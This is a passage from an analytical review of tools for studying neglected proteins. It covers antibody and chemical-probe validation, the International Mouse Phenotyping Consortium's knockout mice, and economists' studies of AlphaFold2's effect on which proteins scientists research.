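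- In a western blot, scientists break up cells and separate the proteins by size, and the antibody marks its target as a band.
- In immunoprecipitation, the antibody pulls its target out of a liquid extract of the cells.
- In immunofluorescence, a fluorescent label on the antibody shows where in the cell the target is.

The antibody sc-138763 failed all three tests in human samples, though it did detect the mouse version of its target, along with other proteins. Fifteen published papers had used it, and those papers had more than 3,000 citations, mostly for reasons unrelated to the antibody. Only one of the 16 antibodies worked in immunofluorescence, and no published paper had used that one yet.

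Earlier studies had used antibodies that failed Laflamme and colleagues' tests, and had placed the protein in the nucleus, the Golgi apparatus, stress granules and several other compartments. With the working antibody, Laflamme and colleagues found it on lysosomes, which break down the cell's waste, and in the fluid around them. One of the earlier studies had also reported lysosomes, so a study that uses a bad antibody can still get the right answer. The group found the highest levels of the protein in macrophages, a type of immune cell. This fits the finding that mice without the gene develop autoimmune disease rather than motor neuron disease, and it gave ALS researchers a reason to study cells other than neurons.

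*C9ORF72*, a 2021 review, credits better antibodies with taking the field from confusing results to a much clearer picture. *Validated assays for the quantification of C9orf72 human pathology* (2024) reports tests of nine commercial antibodies on human stem cells with and without the gene. Four were specific in western blots, but none were specific in cell staining. An antibody that passes in one type of cell can fail in another, especially if the protein is scarcer there.

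### Good probes without the controls

A well-made probe can also mislead if scientists use too much of it or leave out the controls. *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes* (Sterling, Baker and colleagues, 2023) covers 662 papers that used one of eight recommended probes on cells. It scores whether scientists kept to the recommended dose, included the matching inactive molecule, and confirmed the result with a second, chemically unrelated inhibitor. The totals differ between the three practices because some probes have no inactive control or no alternative inhibitor.

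| Practice | Papers where it applied | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended dose | 662 | 22% |
| Inactive control | 420 | 92% |
| Second inhibitor | 509 | 58% |

All three practices were possible for four of the probes. Only 11 of the 267 papers that used those probes (4 percent) followed all three.

The share of papers that exceeded the recommended maximum dose varied widely between probes. It was 2 percent for THZ1, which blocks the kinase CDK7, and 70 percent for UNC0638, which targets two enzymes that modify histones. Even a careful scientist may not know which limit to follow, because recommendations can differ. For the probe UNC1999, the Chemical Probes Portal, a website where experts rate compounds, recommends at most 400 nM, while the SGC allows 3,000 nM. The share of papers that fully complied was 37 percent under the SGC's limit and 10 percent under the Portal's.

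The 4 percent figure is strong evidence that scientists neglect the recommended controls, but it doesn't show how many conclusions would change if they used them. Sterling and colleagues didn't score genetic checks, so a paper that backed up one probe with a knockout would still have fallen short, even though a knockout is arguably the best control. They were more lenient about second inhibitors, accepting almost any other inhibitor of the target as confirmation, including structurally related and unselective ones.

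Their totals also suggest, more encouragingly, that careful papers find readers. The 35 papers that included an inactive control had about 46 citations each, compared with about 20 for the 385 that left it out. The controls may not explain the difference, because better-funded laboratories may be more likely to run controls and to publish in prominent journals.

### Testing antibodies by the hundred

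In 2020 the team behind the C9ORF72 work started YCharOS (Antibody Characterization through Open Science), a Montreal-based part of the SGC that applies the knockout test to many proteins. *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 614 commercial antibodies against 65 proteins, most of them linked to brain diseases. For each protein, the researchers compared normal cells with cells that lacked the gene. For immunofluorescence, they mixed the two kinds of cell in one dish so both appeared in the same image under identical conditions.

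The antibodies were of three types. Polyclonal antibodies are a mixture taken from an immunised animal, and each batch differs. A monoclonal antibody is a single antibody made by a line of cultured cells. Recombinant antibodies come from cells that carry a known DNA sequence for the antibody, so a manufacturer can always make the same one. The table shows the share of each type that passed.

| Test | Polyclonal (258) | Monoclonal (165) | Recombinant (191) |
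|---|---|---|---|
| Western blot | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Immunoprecipitation | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Immunofluorescence | 22% | 31% | 48% |

In western blots, 73 percent of the polyclonal antibodies and 33 percent of the recombinant ones failed. Many of these failures were partial. Among the antibodies that companies recommended for western blots, 21 percent did not detect their target, and another 35 percent detected it but also detected other proteins. The companies' recommendations were unreliable for other uses too. Only 39 percent of the antibodies they recommended for immunofluorescence worked, while 37 percent of those they did not recommend for immunoprecipitation did work.

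Ayoubi and colleagues then looked for papers that had used these antibodies. Of 2,010 papers with western blots, 31 percent had used an antibody that failed the test. For immunofluorescence it was 22 percent of 548 papers, and 88 percent of those offered no evidence that the antibody worked. Some of the scientists who used failed antibodies may have adjusted their methods until the antibody performed better than it did in Montreal, so the share of papers with wrong results is probably lower than these percentages.

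The group shared its data with the manufacturers before publication. The data contradicted the manufacturers' recommendations for 409 antibodies. The companies withdrew 73 of these, changed their advice on 153, and kept selling the other 183 without changing their advice.

*A validated antibody toolbox for ALS research* (Ayoubi, MacDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from tests of 303 antibodies against 33 proteins linked to ALS. In western blots 80 percent detected their target, while 44 percent passed in immunoprecipitation and 46 percent in immunofluorescence. The western blot figure seems to include antibodies that also mark other proteins, so the apparent large improvement on 2023 may not be real. By that looser standard, 79 percent of the antibodies recommended for western blots passed in 2023. The two studies also overlap, because the same ALS project had nominated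 22 of the 65 proteins tested in 2023.

The ALS team found at least one monoclonal or recombinant antibody that works in western blots for 32 of the 33 proteins. It found one that works in immunoprecipitation for 23 proteins and one that works in immunofluorescence for 20. The SGC made new recombinant antibodies for proteins with limited commercial options. One of these was the only antibody out of 16 that could pull the protein profilin-1 out of a cell extract.

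YCharOS has limits too. *A guide to selecting high-performing renewable antibodies for KIF5A (Q12840)*, one of its reports from June 2026, explains that the team doesn't repeat its experiments on separately grown cells and may leave out some widely used polyclonal antibodies. Manufacturers also choose which of their antibodies to submit and have little reason to send their worst, so the failure rate across the whole market could be higher than YCharOS finds.

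### The greater danger for understudied proteins

It took 12 years for anyone to publish strong evidence against MELK, even though the work was in one of the busiest areas of biology and clinical trials were in progress. An error about a protein that only two or three laboratories study could last much longer. It would also distort the record more, because if a protein has four papers and one relied on a bad antibody, a quarter of the published work on it is suspect.

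Specialists on a well-known protein can often spot an odd result because they know roughly where the protein should be and what should happen when they block it. The first scientist to study a protein doesn't know these things, and there may be no second tool for checking the result. According to Ayoubi and colleagues (2023), about 15 percent of human proteins have no monoclonal or recombinant antibody, and another 21 percent have only one or two. The Chemical Probes Portal lists a single inhibitor, GSK-J4, for the KDM6 enzymes, so anyone studying them can't confirm a result with an unrelated probe.

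Companies can rarely afford to check antibodies for obscure proteins, because most antibody products bring in less than $5,000 in total sales, while testing with knockout cells costs about $25,000.

For five of the 33 proteins in the ALS study, the team found no antibody that was specific in immunofluorescence, and could not tell whether the antibodies or the test conditions were at fault. All five had fewer than 300 papers in PubMed, compared with only about half of the full set. This hints that good antibodies are harder to find for less-studied proteins, but five proteins are too few to prove much. The 2023 study, by contrast, found good antibodies for well-studied and poorly studied proteins alike, and concluded that existing catalogues might already cover half of all human proteins. But even the least studied of its 65 proteins had 37 papers, so this estimate may not hold for the proteins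 in Tdark.

### Remedies and their uptake

The Chemical Probes Portal, which helps scientists choose compounds, recommended 321 probes for 281 proteins in 2023. It also listed 248 older compounds that scientists should no longer use to study a particular protein. Sterling and colleagues found only a few recent papers that used these older compounds, which suggests that such warnings have had some effect. But the Portal had given three or four stars to all eight probes in their review, and scientists still neglected the controls.

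Inactive controls add only a few samples to an experiment, but they can give false reassurance. Chemists usually make one by changing a single atom or so of the probe, which can remove its activity against 80 percent of the other proteins the probe hits. If one of those proteins caused the effect, the effect would disappear with the control and wrongly appear to come from the probe's intended target. This is why Sterling and colleagues put particular weight on a second, unrelated probe. They propose a "rule of two", under which every study would use at least two probes, or a probe and its inactive control, at recommended doses.

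A knockout is more convincing, and it would have exposed the problem with OTSSP167 before any patient took the drug. Knockouts are also a better basis for recommending antibodies. The Montreal group confirmed 80 percent (16 of 20) of the antibodies that companies had recommended for immunofluorescence based on genetic tests, but only 38 percent of those recommended on indirect evidence, such as whether the signal matches what scientists already believe about the protein. Knockouts do not work for genes that cells need to survive, as *YCharOS open antibody characterisation data* explains, so scientists have to reduce the levels of those proteins instead of removing them.

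Ayoubi and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing antibodies for every human protein would cost $50 million, not counting the antibodies and the knockout cells. At $25,000 per protein, it would cost about $500 million, so they are assuming that working in bulk would cut costs by 90 percent, which may be too optimistic. They also cite an estimate that scientists waste around $1 billion a year on bad antibodies. Even $500 million would be good value if it prevented a substantial part of that waste.

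Recombinant antibodies did best in the tests, and they should be the same from batch to batch. Part of their advantage may come from being newer, since companies probably check new products more thoroughly. Scientists have been slow to switch to them, and in 2023 still bought more polyclonal antibodies than any other type.

Journal editors have more power than a website because they can refuse to publish. Many cancer journals already expect authors to show an effect with more than one gene-silencing reagent and in at least two cell lines. Sterling and colleagues want similar rules for probes and drew up a checklist for reviewers. However, a rule that required a second probe where none exists could discourage work on neglected proteins. It would be better for journals to accept a knockout as an alternative.

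The clearest change in behaviour so far is that some companies have withdrawn or relabelled antibodies. Some scientists have also changed how they work. One group had reported that a high dose (25 micromolar) of the ERK5 inhibitor XMD8-92 stopped breast cancer cells from multiplying. In *XMD8-92 and JWG-045 exhibit anti-ferroptotic activities, independently of inhibiting ERK5* (2026), the same group used a panel of different ERK5 inhibitors and found that XMD8-92 protects cells from ferroptosis, a form of cell death, without acting through ERK5. There is much less sign of change elsewhere. Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) looked at the most cited monoclonal or recombinant antibody for each of 33 ALS proteins and found that only three had been checked with a genetic test.

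A funder could measure the effect of YCharOS on scientists quite directly. The reports came out at different times for different proteins, and each covers both antibodies that passed and antibodies that failed. If scientists read the reports, use of the failed antibodies should fall after publication compared with use of those that passed. The failed antibodies that companies kept selling would be the most informative, because a fall in their use would have to come from buyers' choices.

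## Knocking out every mouse gene

Disabling a gene, which can expose a bad antibody, can also provide the first clue to what an unfamiliar gene does. According to *Mouse large-scale phenotyping initiatives*, research on about a third of mouse genes had depended on the interests and expertise of individual scientists. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC) instead aims to disable every mouse gene that has a human counterpart, one gene per line of mice, and to give every line the same tests.

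Probes and antibodies make a neglected protein easier to study, but a scientist still has to choose to study it. IMPC does the first experiment itself, and the result may give others a reason to follow up. Isserlin and colleagues had found that a striking effect in knockout mice sometimes drew interest to a nuclear receptor before anyone had a probe for it.

### From frozen cells to living mice

The plan came out of a 2003 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and NIH launched the Knockout Mouse Project (KOMP) in 2006. According to NHGRI (2021), NIH's genome institute, the project made 8,500 lines of embryonic stem cells, each with one disabled gene. Laboratories can freeze these cells and later grow mice from them. The project and its international partners made about 17,500 knockouts in total, but most existed only as frozen cells. Bradley, Anastassiadis and colleagues (2012),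 in *The mammalian gene function resource*, reported only about 1,700 strains of living mice.

In NHGRI's *NIH to make a mightier mouse resource for understanding disease* (2011), NIH announced more than $110 million over five years for KOMP2, a second phase that would test the mice. IMPC began the same year and now includes 21 institutes in 15 countries. KOMP2 has contributed more than half of IMPC's mouse lines, according to NIH's *The BCM Knockout Mouse Production and Phenotyping Project (BCM KOMP2)* (2024).

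*Histopathology reveals correlative and unique phenotypes in a high-throughput mouse phenotyping screen* gives the original timetable as 5,000 lines by 2016 and another 15,000 by 2021. By March 2026 the consortium had tested 10,341 lines, about half the planned 20,000.

Scientists' preferences have also had some influence on which genes were tested first. *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal* (Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues, 2025) describes an "unbiased algorithmic strategy" for choosing genes, which has lately favoured understudied ones. But when the Jackson Laboratory in Maine won its award for the phase that began in 2016, it said it would consult other scientists and include "genes of exceptional interest", according to the biotechnology news service GEN. The order matters while only half the genes are done, though it won't matter much if the consortium eventually tests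 them all.

### How the consortium tests a gene

Each line goes through roughly the same steps:

1. Technicians disable the gene in a standard inbred strain of mouse. They used the stem cells for the early lines and now mostly use CRISPR to delete part of the gene.
2. They breed mice that carry one working and one disabled copy. On average, a quarter of the pups should inherit no working copy. If no such pups survive, the knockout is lethal, and if far fewer than a quarter do, it is "subviable".
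3. For lethal genes, they examine embryos to see how development fails, and they can test adults that have one working copy.
4. They put males and females through a fixed set of tests alongside normal mice. The tests cover body composition, blood chemistry, the skeleton, heart activity, behaviour and other traits.
5. Software compares the mutants with the normal mice, usually adjusting for body weight, and records a "phenotype call" for each significant difference. A phenotype is any observable trait.
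6. The consortium publishes the data free of charge and sends the lines to public repositories, where other scientists can order them.

IMPC (2026) lists about 259,000 mutant mice in its November release, or roughly 24 per line, and about 86,000 normal mice for comparison. With so few mutants per line, the tests can detect large effects but will miss many small ones. For example, the software now records a visible organ abnormality as an effect only if it is at least 25 percentage points more common in mutants than in normal mice. If 10 percent of normal mice have a certain kidney defect, the software records an effect when 5 of 12 mutants have it (42 percent), but not when 4 of 12 do (33 percent).

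### What the mice have revealed

The table shows three recent releases, with figures from IMPC (2024) for release 22, Wilson and colleagues for release 23, and IMPC (2026) for release 24.

| Release | Genes tested | Phenotype calls |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (November 2024) | 9,073 | 111,485 |
| 23 (2025) | 9,277 | 113,803 |
| 24 (March 2026) | 9,605 | 111,664 |

Between releases 23 and 24, the consortium added 328 genes but lost 2,139 calls, presumably because it changed how its software assigns them. Release 25 then added 14,233 calls, again partly because of changes in the analysis. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of discovery. A funder would learn more from the share of genes with a lethal knockout, a previously unknown effect or no detectable effect, but the release announcements don't give these shares. Keener's *Mouse Study Catalogs Gene Functions* gives some idea of what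 to expect, reporting that an early European pilot tested 320 genes and found new functions for about half.

The Jackson Laboratory's award was $28.3 million over five years for 1,000 lines, or about $28,000 per line, including breeding, testing and freezing. At that price, testing the remaining genes, roughly 10,400 out of about 20,000, would cost almost $300 million, three times the budget of IDG.

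Some of the best discoveries began with the viability data. If mice die without a gene but single cells can live without it, the gene probably matters for development, and a fault in the human version may cause a developmental disorder. Wilson and colleagues credit this analysis with helping to link TMEM63B, an ion channel, to severe epilepsies that begin early in life, and the gene SPTBN1 to another disorder of brain development. The mouse data narrowed the search, but geneticists still had to find patients with variants in these genes.

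*IMPC impact on preclinical mouse models* (Hölter, Cacheiro and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which researchers induced acute pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, in KOMP2 mice that lacked the enzyme KMO. The mice had much less inflammation than usual, which suggested that a drug blocking KMO might protect patients. Scientists already knew what reaction KMO carries out, so this was a new use for a known enzyme.

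### Use of the mice and adoption of new genes

IMPC resources are popular. IMPC (2026) counts 8,423 papers that had used its mice, data or materials by January 2026, with more than 393,000 citations. The total was 7,468 in December 2024, and clinical publications had cited 789 of those papers. But the count begins in 2005, six years before IMPC existed, and includes papers by the consortium and its predecessors.

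More importantly, researchers and doctors can use the resource without taking up a neglected gene. A doctor may consult the database to judge whether a patient's genetic variant is harmful and never work on the gene again. A laboratory that has studied a famous gene for years may order a ready-made knockout instead of taking months to make one. Both would count as use, and both are worthwhile, but neither shifts attention toward neglected genes. Hölter and colleagues' examples of impact include *Pparg*, *Fto* and *Tgfbr2*, which many laboratories already studied for their roles in diabetes, obesity and cancer. Free mice make research cheaper on popular genes as well as neglected ones, so they won't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

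Orders for mice would be a better sign of adoption if the repositories reported them by gene. *The mutant mouse resource and research center (MMRRC) consortium* (Agca, Amos-Landgraf and colleagues, 2024) describes the main public repository in the United States, which held 64,796 mutant alleles (altered versions of genes) and had filled 20,225 orders in about 25 years. An order can include several strains, but unless most orders did, most of the alleles have never left the repository. More than 62,000 of the alleles came from large collections, and scientists sent in most of the others themselves.

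Agca and colleagues also counted 3,122 papers that used the repository's mice. *The MMRRC as translational infrastructure for biomedical research* (Magnuson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that found more than 4,000 papers with a possible connection to the repository. Only 1,761 of them reported using its mice, so automatic counts can overstate use.

Orders at Japan's national mouse repository follow popular research topics. *Mouse resources at the RIKEN BioResource Research Center* reports that a model of Alzheimer's disease has been the most requested strain since 2015. Another popular strain, which has a fluorescent marker for autophagy (how cells recycle their own parts), accounts for 108 of the 1,047 papers by users. Neither strain is a knockout of a neglected gene, so this shows only what scientists tend to order when they can choose freely.

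*Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* explains why scientists might hesitate to follow up a candidate gene. The work can take months or years, and choosing the wrong gene can damage a young researcher's career. A consortium mouse reduces this risk if it shows a clear effect. If the tests found nothing, scientists may have even less reason to start.

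### The brain "ignorome"

*Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (Pandey, Lu and colleagues, 2014) measured how slowly scientists take up neglected genes when left to themselves. The study counted the neuroscience papers on each of about 650 genes that are at least eight times more active in the brain than in most other tissues. To avoid false matches, the team paired ambiguous gene names with a more specific keyword and left out papers that only list hundreds of genes.

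The top 5 percent of the genes had about 68 percent of the papers, and the bottom half had 1 percent. The group called the 106 genes with at most one paper each the core "ignorome". These genes were as well connected as the well-studied ones in networks of genes that are active together. The biggest difference was the date of discovery, with a median year of 2002 for the ignorome and 1988 for the well-studied genes. Pandey and colleagues concluded that an early start and scientific fashion explain most of the gap.

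That is plausible, but scientists may have found some genes early because their effects were easier to see. The 100 best-studied genes also had more than twice as many recognisable protein domains (sections with a known structure or function) as the 100 least studied. But across all the genes, domains explained only about 4 percent of the variation in the number of papers per gene.

In 1991, about two-thirds of the genes had no neuroscience papers. Scientists began studying an average of 25 of these a year until 2000, but only 6.4 a year in the five years before the study, which left 67 unstudied. Pandey and colleagues described the decline in unstudied genes as approaching a standstill. But far fewer were left by then, and scientists took up about 8 percent of the remaining genes each year in both periods. Still, this rate did not rise even though neuroscience grew rapidly over those decades,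 so general growth in research seems to be an inefficient way to reach neglected genes.

The study came too early to show whether IMPC made a difference, but its list of 106 genes would be a good basis for a test. An evaluator could count papers by scientists outside the consortium, comparing genes whose mice became available early with genes whose mice came later or are not yet available. Ideally, the evaluator would also separate knockouts with a striking effect from those with none. If papers increased for both groups, access to the mice probably mattered, while an increase only for the first group would suggest that scientists were responding to the results. Economists have used other engineered mice to study similar questions. None of IMPC's published totals separates genes by how much attention they had before, so its effect on which genes scientists choose to study remains unknown.

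### What a standard set of tests misses

A knockout with no detected effect doesn't prove that a gene is unimportant. The KMO mice, for example, showed their advantage only when researchers made them ill, which the standard tests don't do. Only 4 percent of the calls in release 23 came from mice in middle or old age, so the data provide little evidence about genes that protect against late-onset disease. Some tissues also need specialised tests. A separate project examined the immune system in detail, but it covered only about 550 lines, according to IMPC's *9605 total knockout genes phenotyped* (2026).

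An effect can also stay hidden because a related gene makes a similar protein and compensates for the missing one. Researchers would then have to disable both genes to see what they do. Neglected genes don't seem especially prone to this. In Pandey and colleagues' data, the ignorome genes had an average of 2.2 close relatives, compared with 3.0 for the best-studied genes.

IMPC uses a single inbred strain to keep the results comparable, but the effect of a knockout can depend on a mouse's other genes. Hölter and colleagues cite examples involving social behaviour, vision and hearing. A complete knockout is also more drastic than most of the genetic differences between people. *Advances in mouse genetics for the study of human disease* answers this objection with a large study that linked rare single-gene disorders to common diseases. That supports using knockouts to find relevant genes, though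 it doesn't mean a knockout mouse will resemble a patient.

Wilson and colleagues checked how well the mice match human disease, using 2,938 genes that are known to cause a disease in people and have a single clear counterpart in mice. For 1,435 of these genes (49 percent), the mouse shared at least one feature with the human disease. The comparison found no match for the other 1,503, a high failure rate given that one shared feature was enough to count. Some failures reflect real differences between the species, but others arise because the consortium has no test for the relevant symptom or could test only mice with one working copy of the gene. If the tests miss so many genes already known to matter, they will also miss many neglected ones.

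### Slower progress and uncertain funding

IMPC is now unlikely to finish soon. It added 532 genes in the 16 months to March 2026, about 400 a year, and at that rate the remaining 10,400 would take 26 years. NIH had already reduced its support. It gave the Jackson Laboratory's project $6.3 million in 2020 (NIH, *The Jackson Laboratory Knockout Mouse Production and Phenotyping Project (JAX KOMP2)*, 2020) but only $2.7 million in 2022 (NIH's record for 2022). KOMP2's target for its current five-year period is 1,227 genes, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *About the Project*, not many more than the Jackson Laboratory alone had promised in the previous period.

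In 2025 IMPC warned that it could not complete the catalogue by the end of the current funding cycle without more money. It surveyed scientists about what to do next and, in its conference announcement *Insights from the Past, Shaping the Future*, invited opinions on whether the program should continue. One of the main American awards, to the University of California, Davis, now runs until July 2027, according to HigherGov's *UM1OD023221*.

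The shortage of money also weakens the original design, in which the consortium could ignore scientists' preferences as long as it expected to test every gene. If it can afford to test only some of the remaining genes, somebody has to choose them, and scientists who answer a survey will probably favour genes they already have a reason to study. According to IMPC, the program has so far concentrated on "dark genes", those with little or no known function. Keeping that focus would protect neglected genes better than choosing by survey.

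## Protein structures: solving them one at a time and predicting them all at once

IMPC's plan to run the same tests on every gene has a precedent in structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. A protein's structure can show where a drug might bind and offer clues to what the protein does. Most structural biologists study proteins that people are already interested in. From 2000 to 2015, NIH's Protein Structure Initiative instead paid laboratories to solve structures from protein families that had none, whether or not anyone had asked for them.

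### The Protein Structure Initiative

Two proteins that share more than 30 percent of their amino acid sequence almost always fold into the same overall shape. Solving the structure of one protein in a large family therefore gives biologists a rough model of many others, and the Initiative chose its targets on this basis. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites earlier estimates that fewer than 3 percent of the selected proteins ended up in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures. Each structure that ended up there cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

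Many targets failed because solving a structure takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Scientists have to copy the gene, get cells to make the protein, purify it and usually grow it into a crystal to study with X-rays. If each of the four steps worked 40 percent of the time, fewer than 3 percent of targets would pass them all.

An obvious criticism is that nobody was waiting for many of these structures. The Initiative made unfamiliar proteins cheaper to study but gave scientists no new reason to study them. Scientists who have worked on a protein for years know what they want to learn from its structure, but a structure from an unfamiliar family may sit unused in the archive.

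The Initiative's cost per structure compares well with that of ordinary laboratories, which spend about $100,000 to $300,000. The comparison slightly favors the Initiative, because it could give up on a difficult protein and try a related one, while a laboratory interested in one particular protein can't.

A better defence is that most of the benefit went to other people. The first structure in a family makes the next ones easier to solve, but the laboratory that solves it gets little of that benefit and so has little reason to pay for the work. The structures also turned out to be useful for training AI to predict protein structures, which nobody could have counted on in 2000. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 structures released before the end of April 2018. The Initiative's structures were presumably among them, though Mohnen and Gans don't estimate how much they contributed.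 These are good arguments for the Initiative as a way of collecting data, but they don't show that it changed which proteins scientists study.

### AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably near each other in the folded protein, and many such pairs narrow down the possible shapes. In a blind prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 out of 100, which the judges considered about as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, the contest's winners had rarely scored above 40.

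In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put about 365,000 predicted structures online for free, including one for almost every human protein. A year later they had published more than 200 million. Every amino acid in a prediction has a confidence score from 0 to 100, and scores above 70 usually mean the protein's main chain is in the right place.

Economists find the release useful because it was sudden and provided much more new information about some proteins than others. It added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but gave biologists a fairly good structure for those that had none. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, the method that would suit an evaluation of IDG, with the unsolved proteins as the treated group and the solved ones as the comparison.

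Solved proteins initially had 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, depending on how one counts, so comparing the groups' growth rates makes more sense than comparing the number of papers each gained. Suppose papers on solved proteins rose from 100 to 110 and papers on unsolved proteins rose from 10 to 13.2. The first group grew by a factor of 1.10 and the second by 1.32, so the estimated effect is 1.32 / 1.10, or a 20 percent increase. In this example, the gap between the groups still widened, from 90 papers to almost 97.

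### Papers on unsolved and understudied proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, made this comparison using Swiss-Prot, a database whose expert curators link each protein to the papers that contribute most to what is known about it. About 8 percent of the proteins had an experimental structure before the release. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures because they wanted to know whether predictions had affected the rest of biology.

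One of the papers Hill and Stein counted came from a group that studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. The curators linked the paper to eight proteins. Hill and Stein counted it as a full paper for each protein in one version of their analysis and as an eighth of a paper for each in another.

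On average, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on solved ones, and by 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 percent. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before the release. The average effect falls to between 7 and 17 percent if a protein also counts as solved when a related protein that shares at least 30 percent of its sequence has a solved structure. That may be because many proteins in this larger comparison group also gained useful information from the predictions.

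Hill and Stein also checked whether scientists were citing AlphaFold2. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited its main papers about 50 percent more often than papers on solved proteins did, which supports their explanation. But only about 2 percent of all the papers cited AlphaFold2, whereas more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not have existed without its release if the 2024 estimate is right. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists may often use a prediction without citing it, but the difference between these two figures is large enough that something else may have contributed to the additional papers.

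Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug discovery toward the unsolved proteins. They used ChEMBL, a public database of tests that measure how small molecules act on proteins. The estimate is imprecise because only 1 percent of the proteins had any such tests in the period, and drug companies leave much of their work unpublished. Still, a large shift in published work should have been visible.

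Hill and Stein doubt that structural biologists had already solved most of the proteins that would make good drug targets, and point to IDG's estimate of how many druggable proteins have no approved drug. They think it's more likely that a structure isn't enough when nobody knows what the protein does in a disease. Koch and Bajorath gave a similar reason for drug developers' lack of interest in IDG's kinases. Papers on how unsolved proteins affect disease had increased sharply by 2024, so drug research may follow later.

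In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) came closer to measuring neglect. They started with 2.89 million papers that mention genes and used a language model to pick out those that probably relied on structural information. Among these, the share dealing with genes that had no experimental structure was falling before 2021. It then rose, and by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend. Papers that didn't use structural information showed no such change.

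Sun and colleagues then looked at understudied human genes. Stoeger and colleagues had built a model that uses a gene's physical, chemical and biological features to predict how much research it would attract, and on that basis 6,981 of 15,056 human genes were potentially understudied in the early 2010s. Among papers that used protein structures, the share on these genes fell until 2021 and then levelled off. Sun and colleagues describe this as a 29 percent increase relative to 2020, but they are comparing the actual share with what it would have been if the earlier decline had continued. The difference is 3.24 percentage points, or 29 percent of the 2020 share, which implies that the 2020 share was about 11 percent.

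The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the decline would have continued. A share can't fall in a straight line forever, and a decline that was about to slow anyway would look like an effect of AlphaFold2. Laboratories were also reopening after the COVID-19 pandemic, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the reopening as a cause.

### First structures and repeat structures

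Hill and Stein found that structural biologists kept depositing experimental structures at about the same rate after the release of AlphaFold2, which some people had expected to put them out of work. They also found that many used its predictions to help solve those structures. An X-ray experiment doesn't give all the information needed to work out a structure, so crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a related protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before 2021, this was difficult for a protein with no relatives of known structure. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular-replacement structures for proteins without a close relative of known structure started from an AlphaFold2 prediction.

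The predictions had therefore made unfamiliar proteins easier to solve. Whether biologists solved more of them is less clear.

Sun and colleagues grouped proteins in the PDB that share at least 70 percent of their sequence. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group before the previous year. The novel share of structural projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2 was released. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was mostly in proteins for which AlphaFold2 made confident predictions, and it came mainly from papers that cite AlphaFold2. Those papers cover novel proteins 38 percent more often than other papers from the same period. That could mean AlphaFold2 led scientists to novel proteins, or that scientists who were going to study novel proteins anyway had the most use for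 it.

Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by the share of each that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70. They adjusted for other things that affect how often scientists study a protein, including its length, family size, links to disease and number of existing papers and structures. The table shows their estimates for a fully covered protein compared with one with no usable prediction.

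| Type of deposit | Estimated change after AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|
| All structures | Up 41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | Up 64% |
| First structure of an unsolved protein | No rise (estimate: down 31%) |
| New shape of a protein already solved | Up 41% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | Down 49% |
| Structure with a new kind of fold | Down 62% |

The fall in first structures is less certain than it looks, because a test on earlier years suggests that part of it began before AlphaFold2. The other estimates also exaggerate the difference between typical proteins, because very few proteins have no usable prediction. On average, AlphaFold2 predicts 87 percent of a protein with good confidence. The difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14 percent for all structures and 21 percent for further structures of solved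 proteins.

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern by arguing that there is now less to gain from solving a protein's first structure, which mainly reveals its basic shape, because AlphaFold2 provides that shape for free. But many experiments start from the basic shape to study something else, such as how the protein changes when a drug binds to it. A prediction makes those experiments easier but doesn't replace them.

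Qian (2026) also found some substitution. By Hill and Stein's account of that study, structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts very well (with an average confidence above 90), especially those that few other scientists need. Hill and Stein saw hardly any such shift across the field. The average confidence score for newly deposited proteins fell by about one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten. The two results are compatible because Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, and a shift within a class could easily disappear in the overall average.

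In *AI in Science*, a report from the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) matched scientists whose work built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations. The adopters deposited 45 to 49 percent more structures, and their structures were more novel. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that the adopters may already have been more innovative or better funded, which matching on past publications can't fully correct. To partly address this, they also followed scientists who adopted other recent advances in the field and were probably ambitious too. Those scientists had smaller gains on almost every measure.

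### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Hill and Stein found more papers on proteins whose structures hadn't been solved, while Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first experimental structures. Both findings can be true, because a biologist with a good prediction may no longer need an experimental structure. The zebrafish group, for example, could form its hypothesis about Tmem81 without first solving the protein's structure.

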